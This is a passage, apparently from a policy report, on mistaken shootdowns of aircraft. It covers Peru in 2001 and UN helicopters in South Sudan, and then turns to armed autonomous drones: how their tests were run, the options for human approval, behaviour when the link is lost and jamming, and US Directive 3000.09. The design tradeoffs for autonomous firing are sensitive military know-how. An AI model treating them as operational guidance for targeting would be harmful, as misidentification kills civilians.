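Donaldson had phoned the Iquitos airport office two days earlier with a flight plan for the round trip, and the Senate committee considered the plan valid. But he did not report his departure on the return leg, so the Peruvian command post found no active plan.

At about ten o'clock, staff at the Iquitos air base, who knew the plane had spent the night near the border, asked the civil control tower about it so that the tracker would not mistake it for a suspect. The tower replied that the plane was still on the river there. Because the plane had no active flight plan, the base did not tell the command post about the conversation.

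The tracker's crew could have read the plane's registration number, but stayed back to avoid scaring a smuggler across the Brazilian border. At 10:36, once the jet had arrived, the Peruvian officer called the floatplane on three frequencies. Civil aviation had stopped using one of them about four years earlier. Donaldson wasn't listening to the others because his radio was on the long-range band he used to talk to his wife.

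Two minutes later the jet's crew read out the registration, OB-1408. The Peruvian officer had a list that would have shown the plane belonged to a Baptist mission, but he never checked it. He later said he had not heard the number until the last moments. When he passed it to the command post, he asked for permission to fire in the same message, and witnesses there said they had not heard the number. The general had already given permission at 10:41, by telephone from Lima.

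The American crew had doubts throughout. The tracker's pilot said that the plane was flying too high for a smuggler and was not trying to escape, and told the American officer on the ground, "I do not recommend phase three at this time", meaning firing at the plane. The inquiries heard conflicting accounts of whether this advice reached the Peruvian commander. The pilot also objected repeatedly in English, but the Peruvian officer on board didn't understand. The pilot was not certain, however, and at 10:46 said that the plane was turning north and was probably illegal. The plane was turning to follow a bend in the river, where it could land in an emergency.

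By then Donaldson had seen the jet and was calling the Iquitos tower. The Americans heard him 97 seconds before the fatal shots. Their pilot tried to explain that the suspect was talking to air traffic control, and the Peruvian officer answered, "wait a minute". At 10:48 the crew told the officer in English and Spanish to stop the attack, but the jet's shots had already hit the plane.

### How the checks stopped working

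Several people had to agree before the jet could fire, but most of them relied on the same weak evidence, that nobody had found a flight plan. The CIA Inspector General noted that pilots in that region did not consistently file plans, and interviewees said that small planes usually flew over the jungle with their radios off. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of planes without a plan were smuggling, that smugglers never answered the radio, and that 80% of innocent pilots didn't either. A plane's silence would then raise the probability that it was smuggling only from 30% to 35%.

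Crews skipped steps for practical reasons. To give visual signals, the jet had to fly in front of the suspect, which Peruvian pilots considered difficult and dangerous. The jet could not safely fly slower than 130 knots, and the floatplane was flying at 115. Giving all the warnings also gave a real smuggler time to escape. By 1997 the written procedures no longer required visual signals. After a tracker and a jet collided in 1999, joint training focused on flying safely. In every exercise the target was presumed to be a smuggler, and the exercise ended with a simulated shootdown. The tracker's pilot had flown 80 to 100 tracking missions in Peru but had never before seen one go beyond the radio calls.

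Normal flying could also count against a pilot. One CIA official told the Inspector General that crews could shoot down a plane that began to evade them, and said evasion included flying lower or more slowly. The jet's crew reported several times that Donaldson was slowing down and heading for rain.

Supervisors could have corrected this, because the tracker videotaped the interceptions. CIA officers knew of most of the violations but repeatedly reported that crews had followed every step. One manager believed that honest reports would have ended the programme. After the missionaries' deaths, officials told Congress the case was an aberration, and the government paid the victims $8 million on that basis. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone.

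The State Department's investigators knew of no earlier case of mistaken identity. That is weak reassurance. A member of Congress said in an interview reported by CBS News that most of the planes crashed in the jungle and nobody established whether they had been carrying drugs.

The traffic had also changed. In 1995 most interceptions started with a tip from police or intelligence agencies. By 1998 the tips had almost stopped, and crews were following planes they happened to find. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that crews still assumed a target was a smuggler unless somebody proved otherwise. In his calculations for the Pentagon, Ralston also warned that a firing rule can go badly wrong as the share of hostile aircraft falls.

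Peru checked and released hundreds of planes a year under the programme, so it was never purely a shoot-first rule. But once a plane had failed the flight-plan check, the remaining steps did little to clear it, and one crew fired even though it knew the plane's registration number.

The Senate committee found it hard to judge how much the policy had achieved. Coca cultivation in Peru fell by about 70% between 1995 and 2000, but it fell by about as much in Bolivia, which shot down no planes, and more than doubled in Colombia, which had a similar programme. Sparing this plane would have done almost no harm, whoever was on board. It was 40 minutes from Iquitos, and the tracker's pilot had suggested following it to see whether it would land there for a check.

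### The UN helicopter in South Sudan

On 21 December 2012 South Sudan's army shot down a United Nations helicopter in Jonglei state, killing its four Russian crew. The helicopter belonged to UNMISS, the UN peacekeeping mission, and was on a reconnaissance flight. UN News' *Ban and Security Council condemn fatal shooting down of UN helicopter* (2012) describes it as "clearly marked". The army first denied responsibility, then said it had mistaken the helicopter for a Sudanese aircraft supplying rebels, according to Reuters' *South Sudan admits it downed UN helicopter killing four*.

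The army gave conflicting accounts of what the UN mission (UNMISS) had told it. In one, soldiers saw a white aircraft landing and asked UNMISS about it, and UNMISS said it had no flight there. In the other, which an army spokesman gave in RIA Novosti's *S. Sudan Army Says Mistook UN Chopper for Rebel Aircraft* (2012), UNMISS never answered. The UN Secretary-General's statement that day did not mention whether UNMISS had announced the flight in advance, or to whom.

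Both versions are weak grounds for firing. The UN office that receives such a call may not know where every helicopter is, and an unanswered call is even weaker evidence. If the aircraft was landing, the soldiers could also have waited to see who got out.

A week later, South Sudan's ambassador to Moscow offered another explanation, reported in *UN chopper mistaken for Sudanese aircraft, S. Sudan envoy says* (2012). He said Sudanese aircraft with UN markings had often flown over South Sudan. If so, soldiers had some reason to distrust the markings, but how much depends on how common these flights were relative to real UN flights.

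A UN official later told the Security Council that the shootdown was the worst of the government's several breaches of its agreement with the mission (United Nations, 2013).

Some attackers know whose aircraft they are firing at, and better identification would not stop them. In August 2014 a rebel commander accused UNMISS of flying government troops and threatened to shoot down its aircraft. A UN helicopter was then shot down near Bentiu, and UNMISS had not established who was responsible when Eye Radio reported the mission's initial findings. In March 2025 attackers hit a UN helicopter that was evacuating soldiers from Nasir, although UNMISS said it had received assurances of safe passage. A crew member and about 27 soldiers died, and it was not immediately clear whether the helicopter was in the air at the time, according to The Nightly's *General Majur Dak among dozens killed in South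 Sudan attack*.

### A party balloon near El Paso

Counter-drone weapons have made identifying aircraft a problem in peacetime cities too. In February 2026 the US border agency fired a laser near El Paso, Texas, at what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. An American official said the target now appears to have been a metallic party balloon, according to an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio (2026). The Pentagon had permitted the agency to use the laser.

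Late on 10 February, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, but reopened it within hours. The Trump administration blamed an incursion by cartel drones. Several people familiar with the matter instead described a dispute between agencies over the laser, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026). Unnamed officials cited by the German broadcaster DW said the FAA was worried about the risk to air traffic and had planned to discuss it with the Pentagon on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval.

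Destroying a balloon does little harm, but a laser beam that misses its target keeps going and could dazzle a pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration is the agency best placed to know which civil aircraft are nearby.

### What people lose when aid flights stop

A shootdown can also harm people who were not on board. Aid agencies may ground their aircraft until they receive new assurances, and rain makes the roads in much of South Sudan impassable for months. Food and vaccines then arrive late, patients can't reach a surgeon, and agencies may withdraw staff because they could no longer evacuate them in an emergency.

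These losses belong in C, the harm done by destroying an innocent aircraft. In an invented example, soldiers see a helicopter that is either a UN flight with four crew or a rebel supply flight whose cargo would lead to one death. If they count only the UN crew, they should fire only if they are more than 80% sure that it is a rebel flight. If six patients would also die because the UN grounded its helicopters after the attack, the threshold rises to 91%. Soldiers looking at a helicopter are unlikely to think of patients in another town, so their commanders need to allow for those patients when they write the rules.

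## Armed drones that attack aircraft, and where human approval can sit

By December 2026, uncrewed jets had destroyed target aircraft in tests in Turkey and Australia. Two American models had fired missiles at simulated targets, and software had flown a converted fighter through repeated intercepts of a real jet. Manufacturers tend to call all of this "autonomous", but a drone that flies, searches and tracks by itself may still need a person's permission to fire.

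### What the tests have shown

| Aircraft and date | Target | Weapon | Who approved the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, Turkey, November 2025 | Real jet-powered target | Real missile, which hit | Not stated |
| MQ-28, Australia, December 2025 | Real jet-powered target drone | Real missile, which destroyed it | Operator on a crewed radar aircraft |
| MQ-20, United States, January 2026 | Real crewed aircraft | Simulated | Not stated |
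| X-62A, United States, April 2026 | Real crewed aircraft | None reported | No shot reported |
| YFQ-44A, United States, announced July 2026 | Simulated | Real missile, inert | Supervisor on the ground |
| YFQ-42A, United States, announced November 2026 | Simulated | Real missile | Not stated, but Air Force policy requires a person |

The Australian test of Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone is the best documented. According to Boeing (2025), a crewed Super Hornet fighter identified and tracked the target, and an operator on an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, supervised the drone and authorised the attack. The drone then fired an AIM-120, a standard American air-to-air missile, and destroyed a Phoenix target drone over the Woomera range, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". In this report's terms, a human was in the loop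 because the operator approved that particular target.

The MQ-28's software determined when to fire. TWZ's *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales* reports that the drone received only four major commands: take off, circle on patrol, leave the patrol to intercept the target, and arm and release the missile once within firing parameters. Australia plans to bring the aircraft into service in 2028. In a later test in California, an MQ-28 dropped a bomb on a ground target after an operator at a ground station authorised it, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drops bomb in US for first time*.

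Less is known about the Turkish test. *Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that the Kizilelma first hit an aerial target beyond visual range on 29 November 2025. TRT World's *Turkish KIZILELMA becomes first UAV to fire air-to-air missile at jet-powered target*, which relies on a statement from the manufacturer, Baykar, adds that the drone's Turkish radar tracked the target off the Black Sea coast. It does not report who approved the shot. It also calls the Kizilelma the only uncrewed aircraft with a verified ability to fight other aircraft, though Boeing announced the Australian shot nine days after Baykar's statement.

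The American drones belong to a programme called collaborative combat aircraft, which is building uncrewed jets to fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force ordered two models into production in June 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The YFQ-44A was the first of the two to fire a missile. The missile was inert and the target digital, according to an Air Force spokesperson quoted in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). Software found the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, according to *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (New Atlas, 2026). A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the software released the missile.

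The YFQ-42A followed on 30 November, firing an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep the drone hard to detect on radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Its target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Military Times, 2026). These tests show that the drones can release a missile safely, but they can't show whether it would have hit anything.

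Rogoway does not say who approved the YFQ-42A's shot, but under Air Force policy only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from these drones, according to officials in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the parameters describe how to attack a target that a person has approved. If a pilot could also use them to describe which aircraft to attack, the drone would be selecting its own targets.

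Other American tests have used real aircraft as targets without firing at them. On 18 January 2026 an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, tracked a crewed aircraft with an infrared sensor, predicted its course and took a simulated shot, according to New Atlas' *Autonomous MQ-20 Avenger aces simulated air-to-air kill*. In April software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, through 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. A safety pilot was on board the X-62A throughout. The dates are from El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, and the count is from Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

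The X-62A result matters because the software used live infrared data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers usually give such aircraft a clean, simulated target so they can test one problem at a time, whereas real sensor data is noisy and incomplete.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began flying software against a piloted F-16 in close-range mock dogfights in 2023. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that such dogfights are now routine and that the agency's next step is combat beyond visual range. Success in mock dogfights is little evidence that the software is ready for this step, because engineers tell it who its opponent is, and much of the work at long range is identifying the opponent.

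No account of these tests describes a drone having to distinguish an enemy aircraft from airliners, ambulance flights and friendly jets. Five Turkish F-16s flew with the Kizilelma, but they were practising formation flying.

Congress is also interested in weapons for a narrower task, defending against mass attacks by drones and cruise missiles. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force for a plan, due by 31 March 2027, to develop autonomous or semi-autonomous air-to-air weapons for this purpose, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *USAF*. The committee cited Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when American F-15Es helped to stop about 300 drones and missiles. It was worried that interceptors cost far more than the drones they destroy and that stocks are limited. Because the committee has only requested a plan, this case gives no example of a person approving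 a shot.

### Where a person can approve an attack

Designers have several choices between requiring a human to approve every shot and leaving every decision to the drone. The table shows how six of them would handle a mass missile attack, a medevac helicopter that does not answer, and an enemy fighter at long range when the link to the operator works.

| What the drone may do | 40 cruise missiles heading for a city | Silent medevac helicopter | Enemy fighter 80 km away |
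|---|---|---|---|
| Fire when a person approves each shot | Too slow to stop many of them | Safe unless the operator misidentifies it | Attacks if the operator answers in time |
| Attack targets on an approved list | Attacks if the list covers the raid | Safe unless somebody lists it by mistake | Attacks if the fighter is listed |
| Attack only missiles and small drones | Attacks at once | Safe unless the software takes it for a drone | Needs separate approval |
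| Attack anything in a set area at set times | Attacks inside the area | In danger inside the area | Attacks inside the area |
| Fire only in self-defence | Lets them pass | Safe unless the drone mistakes its behaviour for an attack | Waits until the fighter attacks |
| Fire unless a person vetoes it | Attacks after a delay | In danger unless somebody objects in time | Attacks after a delay |

In a large raid, an operator would not have time to approve every shot separately. If 40 cruise missiles are 50 kilometres from a city and flying at 900 kilometres an hour, they will arrive in 200 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds for each could approve attacks on only 20 of them, even if every interceptor then arrived instantly. The operator could instead approve the whole raid as one group, which the Pentagon's directive would still count as human selection of the target. But a mistaken approval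 would then apply to everything in the group, including any friendly jet chasing the missiles.

The Australians tested roughly this kind of approved list, with a single target. Approving a target in advance saves time, but the approval can go out of date before the drone fires. Over Peru in 2001, about seven minutes passed between the general's approval and the fatal shots, long enough for the missionary plane's pilot to start calling the airport. A drone's approvals should therefore expire after a short time. They should also expire whenever the radar loses the target or another aircraft passes close to it, because the drone could otherwise apply the approval to the wrong aircraft.

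Limiting the drone to certain classes of target fits the Senate committee's request. Armies have used one such drone, Israel's Harpy, since the 1990s to find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. This limit protects people only if the software classifies targets correctly, and in 2003 Patriot's computers classified a crewed Tornado as a missile. Software that mislabelled one crewed aircraft in 1,000 as a missile would have made 41 such errors over the 41,000 coalition sorties of that war.

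Designers can make the system less likely to classify an aircraft as a target by mistake by requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree, or by excluding anything large enough to carry a crew. That would help protect the medevac helicopter, but not the wounded Ukrainian soldier who was flown out under a converted bomber drone, because the drone carrying him would still count as a "small drone".

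Geographic limits work best with another rule, because they determine where a drone may fight but not what it may attack. In the January test, the limits applied to the MQ-20's own movements, requiring it to stay inside some zones and avoid others. But a missile or its target can cross a boundary after launch, so the limit has to apply to where the missile would arrive.

TechRadar describes a test in Sweden, also in January 2026, in which a small drone ranked several objects on the ground, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and bombed it. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed the start button. A human was on the loop, because a pilot with a continuous connection was on standby, but the pilot did not step in. The test is good evidence that software on a small drone can select and strike a target by itself. It is much weaker evidence about targeting aircraft, because the target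 was an armoured vehicle on a closed, snow-covered range and would be hard to mistake for an ambulance.

A self-defence rule lets the enemy fighter shoot first. A missile averaging 3,600 kilometres an hour would take 70 seconds to cover 70 kilometres, or less if the drone kept flying towards it. The drone would have time to fire back and turn away, though it might still be lost. Whether that risk is reasonable depends on what the drone is protecting. The drone must also be able to recognise an attack. If the helicopter's crew released flares to protect themselves from the approaching drone, an infrared sensor might mistake the flares for a missile launch.

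With a veto window, the drone attacks unless a person stops it before the time runs out. One person supervising ten drones that each report one contact a minute has an average of six seconds per contact. The Patriot crews' experience showed that a veto adds little when operators have only the computer's information. The window can vary by target, and a distant, slow helicopter does not justify limiting the operator to 20 seconds.

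These choices can also differ by target. A sensible combination would let the drone attack missiles without further approval when it is defending people, require a person to approve each crewed aircraft, or specific group of them, as a target, and make every approval expire. This would let the drone respond to the missile raid and would spare most silent helicopters. Its weakness is that the drone would lose some fights with enemy fighters while waiting for approval.

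### When the link fails

That weakness becomes more serious when the enemy jams the link. The Air Force's July statement says that an operator keeps command of the drone "at all times", but does not cover what happens if jamming makes that impossible. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses contact. There are four main options for an armed drone that loses contact.

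| Setting for a lost link | 40 cruise missiles heading for a city | Silent medevac helicopter | Enemy fighter 80 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Missiles get past the drone | Safe | Drone leaves the fight |
| Stay but hold fire | Missiles get past the drone | Safe | Fighter may destroy the drone |
| Finish an approved attack | Attacks only the missiles already approved | Safe unless somebody approved it by mistake, because nobody can now cancel the attack | Attacks if somebody approved it before the link failed |
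| Fire at will | Attacks | Drone shoots it down | Attacks |

An enemy who knows what a drone does when it loses contact can exploit that. A jammer alone can defeat drones that go home, just as it can defeat missile launchers that hold fire when cut off. TechRadar points out that a drone able to choose targets without a link is essentially immune to jamming, and this is the best military argument for letting it fire at will. But letting it fire at will when it loses contact also lets the enemy decide when the owner loses control of it. By switching on a jammer as an airliner approached, the enemy could turn a supervised drone into one that fires at anything it can't identify, and the owner would get the blame.

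Letting a drone finish an approved attack is a reasonable compromise if the approval is recent and the drone has tracked the target without a break. It makes jamming less useful, because the enemy would have to jam the link before the operator approved the attack, but the drone still couldn't attack a fighter that appeared after the link was jammed.

A drone that stays but holds fire can still be useful. It can keep tracking the contact, try to pass the information to a nearby crewed aircraft by another route, or make the enemy waste a missile. The setting can also vary by target. A drone guarding a city could keep its permission to attack missiles after losing communications but hold fire on everything else, so it would still be of some use in a raid without endangering the helicopter. Commanders would still need to set a time limit, since a permission that made sense during the raid might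 be dangerous an hour later, when rescue flights had taken off.

### Could machines identify aircraft better than people?

Human approval is an imperfect protection. Most of the people killed in the cases described so far died after a person had approved the shot. In the 2018 CNA study, Larry Lewis notes that friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003. Lewis also describes an attack in Afghanistan in February 2010 that caused 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching a drone's video had told its crew that children were present, but the crew did not tell the soldiers who decided to attack.

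Lewis therefore wants governments to compare how often weapons attack the wrong target with and without autonomy. If autonomous weapons made this mistake less often, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires. This is a stronger position than simply trusting the machine, because a higher error rate would count against using autonomous weapons.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, takes a similar view in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings uses the 1994 Black Hawk shoot-down to show how time pressure leads people to overlook relevant evidence. Cummings argues that armed forces would be obliged to use a machine that had proved better than people at identifying moving targets, but that people should keep the task until then. Cummings would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the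 forces that buy from them, and would end American weapons makers' protection from liability when their products cause battlefield accidents.

The third supporter, David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, changed his mind. He chaired a 2014 commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from combatants. In 2026 he told the Guardian that machines could now attack lawful targets in a way that reflected sound moral reasoning, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. He expects that people will have to be on the loop because wars will move too fast for them to approve each attack. Before a mission, an operator would set the importance of six variables that guide the drone's decisions, and could also enter the expected share of civilians near the target.

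Chris Cole, who directs the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called this "as ridiculous as it is dangerous". He argues that AI only processes data and cannot judge whether someone is a civilian or whether a death is proportionate to the military gain. His objection is stronger for attacks on people on the ground than for telling an airliner from a fighter, which is largely a matter of measurement. Setting the weights in advance, as Omand proposes, resembles choosing C and H, which represent how bad each kind of mistake would be, and it is sensible to have a person do that calmly before take-off. The problem in the air is that this does not improve the estimate of p, the probability that the aircraft is hostile. A drone with carefully chosen values will still shoot down an airliner if it calculates a 99.9% probability that the airliner is a bomber.

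Better sensors also do not guarantee fewer mistakes. Lewis reports that in Afghanistan, human-operated drones had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. He attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the figure applies to one period of one war. The same faults contributed to the loss of the Black Hawks, and new identification software would not fix those faults.

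Software also tends to do worst on cases that were rare or absent in its training data. Cummings's 2019 example is an image-recognition program that recognised road vehicles in normal positions but misidentified them in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. Such programs have improved greatly since, but a high overall success rate can still hide errors on rare cases. Heavy drones only occasionally carry a casualty, for example, so software could be right about almost every flight and still wrong about every rescue flight. Developers would therefore have to report the error rate separately for ambulance flights, damaged aircraft, airliners off their route and other unusual cases.

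An enemy can create unusual cases on purpose. Cummings notes that researchers had already fooled software that reads street signs and recognises faces. An enemy who captured a drone could try disguises on its software until one worked, then use that disguise against the whole fleet. People fall for disguises too, but a pilot may look again at an aircraft that seems odd for a reason nobody thought to program.

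Lewis also draws a warning from self-driving cars. A 2015 study found them five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. The crashes happened because the cars obeyed the rules of the road without anticipating drivers who didn't. More recent cars may do much better, but obeying the rules is still different from avoiding accidents. A drone could follow its rules of engagement perfectly and still destroy an airliner whose pilot had missed a radio call.

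Whether machines are better depends on error rates, and none of the accounts of the tests described above gives one for identifying aircraft. They report hits and successful intercepts. The X-62A's 27 intercepts were not separate tests of identification. Even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of about 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake.

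The human record that a machine has to beat is also better than the disasters suggest. In 2003, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Showing with the same confidence that a new system does better would take about 60,000 flights without a mistaken shot. Nobody will stage that many with real aircraft, so the evidence would have to come mainly from simulations, which are only as reliable as their designers' guesses about the next war.

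Air forces could collect some of this evidence more cheaply by running the software on crewed patrols without connecting it to a weapon. It would label every contact, and analysts would later compare its labels with the pilots' and with what each aircraft turned out to be. Patrols near busy air routes would soon encounter thousands of airliners but very few enemy fighters. Peacetime airliners also mostly have working transponders and fly where controllers expect them, so good results would be weak evidence of how the software would perform amid jamming in the first hours of a war.

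Even convincing results would support only part of the case for firing first. If a drone could identify aircraft better than any pilot, that would be a good reason to let it identify them. But under a shoot-first rule, the drone would also fire on aircraft it failed to identify, and its accuracy in identifying others would not protect the people on board.

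## Rules on human control in the United States and at the United Nations

No American or international rule on autonomous weapons expressly forbids a drone from firing on every aircraft it cannot identify. American policy requires testing, reviews and a flexible amount of human judgment. Governments at the United Nations have agreed on a non-binding text and will continue talks until 2028. The main legal obstacle to firing on all unidentified aircraft is still the older duty to verify a target before attacking it.

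### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

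The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons and that human judgment does not require manual control. People can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who studied the air traffic, chose a patrol area and set a time limit before activating a drone might therefore satisfy the directive, even if nobody approved the individual shots.

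The Pentagon's directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and much of its text sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets. The Pentagon's public statements can suggest otherwise. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how forces use many of their weapons.

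Before forces use such a weapon, testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unexpected behaviour, check that engineers can reprogram the software quickly, and test again after changes. The Department of Defense's research chief is responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures, so the directive alone would not rule out a drone that mistakes one airliner in a thousand for a bomber.

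Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces receive them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change in the intended targets requires a new review, so a drone approved to attack cruise missiles would need another review before it could select crewed aircraft. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but must now notify Congress.

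### Exemptions for defence

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review but not from its other requirements. These include semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. Two other exemptions matter more for air defence, and both require a human on the loop.

One covers weapons that stop sudden or mass attacks on bases with people in them, or on crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. The other covers weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, even if the attack is not sudden or large.

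Both apply only to "materiel" targets, which broadly means equipment, but they do not exclude equipment with a crew inside. A supervised drone that selected approaching aircraft as targets to protect itself might therefore avoid the senior review. The rule would then be lenient where the case for firing first is weakest, because the drone has no crew to lose. Pentagon lawyers could reasonably object that a drone hunting aircraft deep in hostile airspace is attacking, not defending itself.

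### When communications fail

The directive has no separate rule for a lost link. It counts jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of "failure", and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Minimising here means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

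A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from its operator. Jamming would prevent a drone from getting that input, so it would have to break off. A drone still within its limits could continue to select targets without a link if the officials had approved it for that use.

The exemptions for supervised weapons are probably narrower. By definition, the operator of such a weapon can stop an attack even when the weapon has failed, and the directive treats jamming as a cause of failure. A drone that keeps choosing targets when its operator cannot reach it does not seem to fit that definition, so it should need the senior review. The directive does not state this explicitly, but a future version could do so in one sentence.

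A drone instructed to fire on anything unidentified counts as autonomous under the directive, so it would normally go to the senior reviewers. They would have good grounds to reject it, because the instruction does little to protect non-targets and conflicts with the duty to verify. They would not have to reject it just because nobody approved each shot.

The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows. If a commander ordered a drone to attack everything unidentified and it hit an airliner, the commander would presumably deny having meant to hit it, but the drone would have followed the order. The drone could therefore pass tests that checked only whether it followed its instructions.

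### New doctrine and a missed deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person starts each action. It also describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. It says the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

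Like Frank Kendall's argument, this supports letting a machine act without waiting for a person, but not letting it fire at an unidentified target. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and their rules of engagement. The doctrine itself neither forbids nor authorises a drone that fires before identifying its target.

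When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Army crews typically run Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the statement is true only if the Pentagon does not count Patriot's software as AI.

On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, supports regular revision because AI is changing so quickly. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that chooses targets and assigns them to weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. For example, a command network might label an aircraft hostile and send the nearest drone to attack it. If no person made that assignment,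 the network selected the target, and reviewers who examined only the drone would miss the part most likely to misidentify an airliner.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act five days later. As Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports, the draft urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons but would write several safeguards into law:

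- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and to intervene or end its attack.
- A fail-safe must let people take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also make the directive's review process law. Supervision would be of little use if operators had only seconds to object, as the Patriot crews did. It is also unclear whether a drone would comply if it allowed supervision while the link worked but kept attacking after the enemy jammed the link. As long as the link held, a supervised drone that fired on every unidentified aircraft could meet the requirements for supervision, intervention and record-keeping. The draft would forbid such attacks mainly through another clause, which requires weapons to operate in compliance with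 international law.

The reports of near misses could be the most useful addition. Black Hawk pilots had complained about repeated radar lock-ons months before the 1994 shoot-down, and a central record might have helped such complaints reach someone who could act on them. But the draft gives much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

These requirements will take effect only if the final act includes them. In October, only the Senate's version of the draft still had a related section that would create a command for robotic and autonomous weapons, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

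Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to warn against a rushed update of the directive. He asked what the Pentagon would do about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published some of his questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Another was whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might cause an incident to make the United States lose its bases or overflight rights. An enemy could do this by luring a drone into firing on an airliner.

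The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a new directive in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no public report of one had appeared by early December. It is not known whether Hegseth has approved a new version or what it requires. By law he must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress may find out before the public does.

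Hegseth has meanwhile moved quickly to put more uncrewed weapons into service. On 28 September he told the services to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. This comparison is sensible if they fully count the harm to other aircraft. The memo does not change the rules on when forces may fire.

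Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes deadlines for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and discussing new powers with Congress. None of these deadlines concerns the overdue directive.

### The experts' text at the United Nations

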